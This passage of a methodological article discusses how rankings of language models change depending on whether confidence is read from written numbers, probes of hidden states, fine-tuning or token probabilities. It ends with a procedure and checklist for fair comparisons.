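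The probe ranking also depends on which layers are used. It is only weakly related to the written ranking when it uses each model's best layer, but when Yuchi and colleagues averaged probe accuracy over the first three layers, it correlated strongly with written accuracy across the seven models. They suggest that information available early is more useful to the rest of the network.

Fine-tuning on the task produces a third ranking. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes first with 96.4%, Mistral-7B rises from last to third, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B falls from second to last with 84.1%. This ranking has a correlation of −0.14 with the original written ranking and 0.07 with the probe ranking.

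Some of the scores are also too close together to rank the models reliably. On 1,600 test pairs, the standard error of a written accuracy near 50% is about 1.25 percentage points, so the 0.8-point difference between Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B could easily be chance. The same is true of the 0.4-point difference between the two best probes.

The order of the models changes similarly on factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues compared the models' greedy answers with answers that a probe picked from 1,000 samples. In a further test, they added the correct answer to the candidates whenever the model had not produced it.

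| Model | Greedy answer (% correct) | Picked by probe | Picked by probe, correct answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.7 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 25.4 | 34.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.8 | 22.0 | 33.9 |

Gemma ranks first by greedy answers, though its lead over Llama could be due to chance. In the final column, it is clearly last. It had the largest gap of the three models in ranking candidate answers, but it gained the least accuracy from the probe.

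### When the scale suits some models better

Using the same scale for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. Dai and Wang measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well it does the task. A value of 1 means that confidence captures all the information available from task performance.

| Model | Scale 0–100 | Scale 0–20 | Scale 60–100 |
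|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

All six models did better on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale, and their order stayed the same. On a 60–100 scale, Qwen3-235B fell from third to fifth. So the ranking is fairly robust to a sensible change of scale but not to an awkward one.

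Awkward scales also produce more invalid answers from some models than from others. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence between 3 and 38, 8.6% of GPT-5.2's answers and 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's were well outside the range. Dropping those answers would remove more than twice as many cases for Qwen3-30B as for GPT-5.2.

### Whether a number keeps its meaning

Psychologists have a name for the property that such comparisons need. *Position* (2025), a paper on giving human tests to AI systems, defines measurement invariance as whether test items measure the same thing across groups. A simple model of a rating is

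stated number = a + b × quantity + noise

Suppose two judges rate the severity of accidents and b is 1 for both, but a is 0 for the first judge and 1 for the second. Either judge can rank the accidents, but the second judge's average rating will be one point higher for identical accidents, so comparing the averages would be misleading. If b also differs, equal differences in severity produce unequal differences in the two judges' ratings.

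*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) separates this problem from prompt sensitivity. Testing one model with several prompts shows whether its numbers are stable, but comparing average levels between models requires evidence that the models have the same a and the same b. A happiness rating cannot be checked against anything outside the model, so equal averages from two models do not show that their internal states are alike.

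Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether confidence keeps its order when the form of the request changes. They fixed their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six sets of questions, three on facts and three on mathematics. With 500 questions per combination of model and question set, this gave 15,000 cases. The models expressed their confidence in three ways:

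- Format A asked for a whole number from 0 to 100.
- Format B asked for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea".
- Format C let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing.

The researchers required a Spearman correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats. The correlations were 0.126 for A and B, −0.069 for A and C, and 0.247 for B and C.

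Part of the failure comes from bunching, since 87% of the numbers in format A were 90 or higher, which leaves little order to compare. But the formats also contradicted each other. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected score for giving it in format C is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

This is above zero whenever p is more than two thirds, and is 0.7 when p is 0.9. A model that acted on a confidence of 90% would never pass, yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they stated a confidence of at least 90%.

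The paper's abstract understates the change by calling the prompts "slightly different". Giving a percentage, choosing a verbal label and placing a bet with a penalty are different tasks, and a model may do one much better than another. Studies that change only the wording have found far more stable answers. *Look It Up* (2025) compares two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1. On 100 questions, the two sets of numbers had Pearson correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, with and without web search. Both models are also much larger than the Qwen models, so size may explain some of the difference in stability.

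Stability is easy to achieve with numbers that carry little information. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, using ten wordings of the instruction to answer. They measured robustness as

robustness = 1 − average standard deviation across wordings

Stated confidence had a robustness of 0.99 on science questions and 0.98 on questions about people, places and works, so it typically changed by only 1 or 2 percentage points. A model that always wrote 95 would score a perfect 1, so the researchers also measured how much more confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers. For stated confidence, the gap was only about 3 points on the first set and 7 on the second. A probe that read the end of the answer was less robust, at 0.89 and 0.92, but it separated right from wrong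 answers better, with an AUROC of 0.75 and 0.88, compared with 0.64 and 0.66 for stated confidence.

### The measure can choose the winner

Ghosh and colleagues also compared three confidence signals after calibrating them. One was the five-label rating, converted to probabilities. Another was a probe trained to predict whether the model's sampled answers would agree, and the third was the agreement among ten samples. To compare them, the researchers split the Brier score into three parts:

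Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between levels of confidence, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers and is the same for every signal.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
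| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The stated labels had the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score. Their calibrated values stayed close to the overall accuracy, which kept ECE low but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Agreement had the highest ECE and the best Brier score, and it took about ten times as much compute as one answer.

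These results cover the 842 test questions for which all three signals were available, from 10 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. Before this restriction, the averages were taken over different sets of questions, because the stated labels covered 1,166 questions and agreement covered 2,451. The researchers had also planned to compare the 7-billion-parameter base model with its instruction-tuned version, but they could not because the base model used essentially two of the five labels and failed their test for a usable signal.

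### Where the token probabilities come from

Anyone comparing stated confidence with token probabilities must also choose the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only this text. They measured token confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, it is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

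One study tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, giving 20 settings. The AUROC of stated confidence averaged 0.702. The table shows the average for token confidence.

| Text before the answer | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.568 |
| A request for a short answer | 0.721 |
| A request for an answer and its probability | 0.757 |

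A researcher who used the question alone would conclude that stated confidence was much better, but one who used the full request would conclude the opposite. The better method differed between these two contexts in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only cases where the 95% intervals supported both conclusions. A similar shift appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Average token confidence rose from 0.149 after the question alone to 0.732 after the full request, so a system that accepted answers above 0.5 would behave very differently in the two contexts. Kim and Kang argue that no context is neutral and researchers should read the probabilities in the context where the score will be used.

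These problems would remain even if all the models rated the same set of answers. When Kim and Kang supplied correct answers, stated confidence was 11 percentage points higher for the dataset's main spelling of an answer than for the first alternative on its list. Stated confidence was only 6 points higher for the right answer than for a plausible wrong one. On questions a model had got wrong, its stated confidence was 4 points higher for its own wrong answer than for another model's.

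### Choosing a readout for the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable readout |
|---|---|
| Judge what users will receive | Written number, with the prompt and settings users will have |
| Choose which answers to check | The score that ranks answers best among those available in use |
| Find out what a model could learn to write | Written number after fine-tuning on the same labels |
| Find out what a model has registered | Probe on the hidden state, with controls |

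If people will act on the number a model writes, errors in that number matter even when the hidden state contains the right answer. A user who asks Llama-2-7B which of two numbers is larger gets the right answer about half the time, although a probe of its hidden states is 98.4% accurate. The hidden state is useful to a developer deciding whether to train the model further, or to a researcher checking whether it contains information about a risk that the model does not report. Even then, a probe shows only that the information is available. Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence of what the model could learn to write, and Llama-2-7B reached 94.4% accuracy after fine-tuning.

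The purpose also determines which kind of stability matters. Xia and colleagues recommend confidence that is steady under rewording for user-facing systems that decide when to abstain. A system that chooses among several candidate answers needs confidence that changes when the answer does.

With closed models, researchers can use only the output text and sometimes token probabilities. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, says that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message stating that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned token probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not.

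A comparison that includes closed models needs a readout that works for every model, usually written numbers or averages of repeated samples. Otherwise, differences in scores can come from the readout method rather than the models. On the number comparisons, GPT-4.1's written answers scored 94.2% and Qwen3-8B's scored 70.0%, but Qwen3-8B's probe scored 98.9%. Comparing that probe with GPT-4.1's written answers could make the smaller model seem better. Researchers can still report probe results for the open models in a separate table.

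### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Decide what the comparison is for, and choose one readout that every model supports.
2. Give all the models the same questions. Compare them on the cases where every model gave a usable answer, and also report a result that counts refusals and invalid answers as failures.
3. Try several wordings and scales, and swap the order of any options or worked examples. Report one common prompt for all the models, and also each model's best prompt, chosen on separate questions with the same number of attempts.
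4. If a probe gets labelled examples, give the same examples to the alternatives, through fine-tuning, recalibration or the prompt. Choose the probe's layer and settings without using the test questions.
5. Calculate an interval for the difference between models from their answers to the same questions.
6. Check whether the order of the models survives reasonable changes to the prompt, the scale and the measure. If it does not, report the range of results instead of a single ranking.

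The fifth step can change the conclusion. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, and only the first is right on 90 of them while only the second is right on 60. The first model leads by 3 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

√(90 + 60 − 30²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0122

or 1.2 points, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. If both models are right about 70% of the time, treating their results as independent would give a standard error of about 2 points and leave the lead in doubt.

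Kim and Kang provide a checklist for comparing stated confidence with token confidence. A version for any comparison of stated numbers and hidden states would include:

- the full wording of the prompt, with system messages and worked examples
- the scale and any labels on its ends
- the decoding method, temperature and number of samples
- the rule for extracting the number and, for confidence, the rule for marking answers right or wrong
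- the number of refusals and invalid answers for each model, and how the scores treat them
- the number and source of labelled examples that each method used
- the token position and layer of the probe, and how the researchers chose them
- the results of baselines, including one that reads only the words of the prompt
- intervals for the differences between models and between methods
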